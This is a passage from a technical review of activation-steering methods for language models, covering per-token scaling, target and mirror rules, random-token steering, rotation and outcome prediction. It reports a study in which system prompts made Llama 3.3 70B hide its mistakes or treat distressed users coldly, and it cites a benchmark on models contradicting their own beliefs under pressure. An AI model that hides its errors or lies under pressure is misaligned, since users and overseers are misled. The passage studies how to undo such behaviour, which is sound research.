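On the refusal task, a fixed coefficient of 1 did almost as well as the adaptive rule and gave lower perplexity. The adaptive rule did better on the other two tasks, but perhaps only because it steered more strongly. On Gemma-2-2B, its average coefficient across layers and tokens was 2.6 and 4.1 times that of the fixed method on those tasks, but only 1.5 times on refusal. A fixed coefficient tuned to each task would have been a fairer comparison. MERA was also at a disadvantage, because Vogels and colleagues calibrated its target on a spam-detection dataset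 and used that target for every task.

### Steering only where the unwanted behaviour appears

A push against toxicity has nothing to correct in harmless text and can still damage it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, therefore scale the push at each token. For an added vector, their rule is

h ← h + gλv

where λ is the overall coefficient and g is a number between 0 and 1. A small classifier at each layer supplies g, its estimate of the probability that the activation comes from toxic text. It learns from 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. With λ at 10, a token with a g of 0.9 gets a coefficient of 9, while one with a g of 0.05 gets 0.5.

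To compare the methods fairly, they used each method's best λ among the values that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows how toxic the models' replies were to prompts written to provoke toxicity.

| Model | Unsteered | Contrastive Activation Addition | The same with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
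| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

Scaling also reduced toxicity when they combined it with two other steering methods, in all three models.

Both parts of the budget use harmless text, where g should be close to zero. The method can therefore use a larger λ, but the budget is little guide to the quality of the text it actually steers. For example, researchers in the same study steered a model away from bananas, with λ at 2 for the scaled method and 1 for the ordinary one. After a prompt about an old man in a forest, the model continued the story under the scaled method but switched to computer code under the ordinary one. But after a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the model produced a muddled passage about a text file under the scaled method.

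### Correcting tokens below a target value

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) set the steering strength for each token by how far its activation has to move. They used system prompts to tell Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes or treat distressed users coldly, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

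A linear classifier supplies both the steering direction and a boundary m between the two behaviours. Let ρ be a token's projection on that direction. If ρ is at or above m, the token gets no push. If it is below m, one of two rules applies:

- The target rule moves ρ to a fixed value on the other side of the boundary.
- The mirror rule adds 2α(m − ρ), so with α at 1 the token ends up equally far beyond the boundary.

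With the boundary at 0, a target of 10 and a mirror coefficient of 4, a token at −3 gets a push of 13 from the target rule and 24 from the mirror rule. A token at −0.1 gets a push of 10.1 from the target rule and 0.8 from the mirror rule.

For each method, the researchers chose the layer and coefficient that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its level under a normal prompt. Trait and coherence scores run from 0 to 100.

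| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | 82.2 | 81 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | not given | 25 | 88 | not given |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target rule | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

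All three methods met the coherence budget for honesty, but two of them lowered MMLU scores by 13 to 16 points. If the model will be used to answer exam questions, step 3 should include some.

The target rule's loss occurs because it pushes a token just below the honesty boundary almost as hard as one far below it, and in Llama, ordinary text with no bearing on honesty often falls near or below that boundary. The mirror rule barely moves tokens just below the boundary.

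Neither rule keeps activations in their usual range. The target for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses, though whole-response averages vary less than single tokens do. With the mirror coefficient of 4 used for honesty, a token that starts below the boundary ends up seven times as far above it. The benefit seems to come mostly from leaving other tokens unchanged.

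The difference grew in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 conversations of five turns for honesty and 40 of ten turns for compassion, with a second copy of the model playing the user. All three methods restored the trait throughout. With the fixed coefficient, coherence declined over the ten-turn conversations, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. That share rose less with the target rule and stayed stable with the mirror rule. Replies generated with the fixed coefficient also reused the most sentences from earlier turns.

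On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the frozen honesty settings raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule, 77.1% with the fixed coefficient and 75.5% with the mirror rule. On Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed coefficient restored more honesty in the original scenarios than either alternative (80, against 66 and 54), with similar coherence. The selective rules therefore have fewer side effects but do not consistently change behaviour more than the fixed coefficient does.

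The choice of which tokens to steer mattered more than the rule for setting the coefficient. With the same layer and fixed coefficient, Llama's honesty score was 75 when the researchers steered both the prompt and the reply, but 38 when they steered only the reply.

### Steering a random share of the tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues reduce the total dose without trying to identify the tokens that need it. At each token, they add αv with probability p and otherwise do nothing. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity that steering every token achieved. The results for Gemma-2-2B, with the coefficient held constant, depend more on the task:

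| Probability of steering a token | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in toxicity | 0.122 | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.252 | 0.263 |
| Gain in the probability of fear | 0.012 | 0.055 | 0.108 | 0.165 | 0.251 |

Steering half the tokens gave 90% of the toxicity reduction at p = 0.9, but only 43% of the gain in fear. Perplexity and repetition fell as p fell.

The researchers found that the best coefficient α rose as p fell and fewer tokens were steered. With fewer injections, each must be stronger to change behaviour as much, and it can be stronger because the unsteered tokens lower the average damage to fluency. If the damage at each steered token grows with α², as it does for small pushes in the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the average damage is proportional to pα². Cutting p from 1 to 0.25 then allows α to double, from 30 to 60, without increasing the average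 damage.

But the average push, pα, falls from 30 to 15. Keeping it at 30 would take a coefficient of 120 and do four times the damage. On this reasoning, a weak push at every token is better than a strong push at a few, unless the weak push is below the flip point. A push that crosses the flip point at some tokens can put frightened words into the text, and the model may then continue in the same tone without further steering. This could explain why rare, strong pushes work, but the main experiment doesn't test this explanation. The experiment compares sparse and full steering at the same coefficient, so a lower coefficient at every token might have improved fluency just as much.

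### Turning the stream without lengthening it

Norm-preserving methods change the direction of the residual stream but not its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a plane chosen to contain the target behaviour, and argues that this leaves features outside the plane unchanged and keeps the text coherent.

The length of the residual stream hardly varies at a given layer in some models, but not in all. This low variation, which *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports, is the usual reason for preserving length when steering. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the stream at the last prompt token, three-quarters of the way through the network. The standard deviation of its length was 6% to 9% of the mean in six Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B.

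They also separated the effects of angle and length with the rule

h ← βr(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) · û)

Here r is the stream's original length, v̂ is the unit vector in the steering direction, and û is the unit vector along the part of the stream perpendicular to v̂. The experimenter chooses γ, the cosine between the steered stream and v̂, and β, the factor by which the stream's length changes. Pure rotation has a β of 1. If the stream starts perpendicular to v̂, adding a multiple of v̂ gives a β of almost 1 for small rotations and about 1.4 when γ is 0.7.

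Rotation and addition performed about equally well at small angles, but at large angles pure rotation caused much higher perplexity on Wikipedia text and lower MMLU accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 1.2 at a γ of 0.7 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores for the target behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The best β may be higher, since 1.2 was the largest value tested.

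Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer stream has more room for information other than the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, because β scales the concept and everything else equally, and the next layer discards the overall length. A longer stream more likely helps by reducing the effect of later updates. If the next layer computes the same update from a shorter and a longer stream, that update changes the direction of the longer one less. This would limit the damage if strong steering causes disruptive updates.

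Not every steering method benefits from restoring the activation's original length. Doing so made little difference when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same fixed vector to every token. Eshraghi and colleagues cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 in Gemma-2-2B by restoring the length, capping the activation's projection on the steering direction, and penalising repeated words. They applied all three together, so the cap or the penalty, rather than the restored length, may account for most of the drop.

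Rotation can also vary by token, and methods differ in which tokens they rotate most. The spherical method described in *Steering Geometry* (2026) rotates an activation only if it points sufficiently towards the opposite of the target. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) instead sets a higher target for activations that already align with the steering direction, to avoid large rotations in unrelated text. The basin rule of Finlayson and colleagues uses the network's response to choose the push.

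### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Testing a coefficient normally means generating a full reply and having a judge score it. Fan and colleagues built a predictor, SteerBoost, that needs only the beginning of the reply:

1. Generate the first few tokens with steering on.
2. Run the unsteered model over the same tokens.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers and at up to four of the first six tokens.
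4. Feed the differences to a set of decision trees, which predicts whether the full reply will be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

The researchers trained and tested SteerBoost on ASTEER, their collection of labelled steering outcomes. They measured its accuracy with macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.8 on new prompts for familiar concepts and 0.72 on unseen concepts. Outcomes for probe vectors were harder to predict, with scores of 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen concepts.

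SteerBoost correctly identified 87% to 93% of over-steered replies, but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the predictive information, so a collapse is often detectable before the text looks wrong. The direction in which steering moved the activations was more informative than the distance.

One way to choose a coefficient for a prompt is to rank all 45 candidates by predicted chance of success, then generate full replies starting with the most promising and stop at the first success. With a limit of 20 full replies, this found a working coefficient about 98% as often as testing every candidate, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

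This search still needs a judge to check each attempt, and the chance of at least one wrong judgement grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, there is a 60% chance that it will pass at least one of 45 failed replies. The exhaustive search used as the benchmark has the same weakness, so some of its successes may be mistakes.

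### Small models and large ones

Most of these gains come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the studies differ in how strong a baseline they chose.

| Method | Models tested | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | six, 1B to 9B | two untuned fixed coefficients, and MERA |
| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | three, 1.5B to 7B | methods tuned to the same quality budget |
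| Random share of tokens | two, 2B and 8B | the same coefficient at every token |
| SteerBoost | three, 1.7B to 3B | exhaustive search and simpler searches |
| Target and mirror rules | two, 27B and 70B | a fixed coefficient tuned to the same coherence budget |
| Rotation with adjusted length | seven, 1B to 70B | pure rotation to the same angle |

On small models, the evidence is clearest for dynamic scaling, because every method in that comparison had the same budget. Dynamic scaling cut the toxicity left after ordinary steering by 37% in the 1.5B model, 23% in the 2B model and 31% in the 7B model, with no apparent trend by model size.

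The best evidence on large models concerns side effects. The mirror rule preserved the 70B model's abilities much better than a fixed coefficient did. Aparin and Gaintseva found that strong rotations raised perplexity more in their 70B model than in the smaller models, though extra length helped the 70B model too. An angle that a small model tolerates may therefore be too large for a 70B model.

The best layer also changes between models. Herbster and colleagues got their best results about a third of the way through Llama 3.3 70B and halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, so they recommend a new sweep for each model. They found that it is enough to sweep the middle layers with a small set of prompts, which limits the computation needed.
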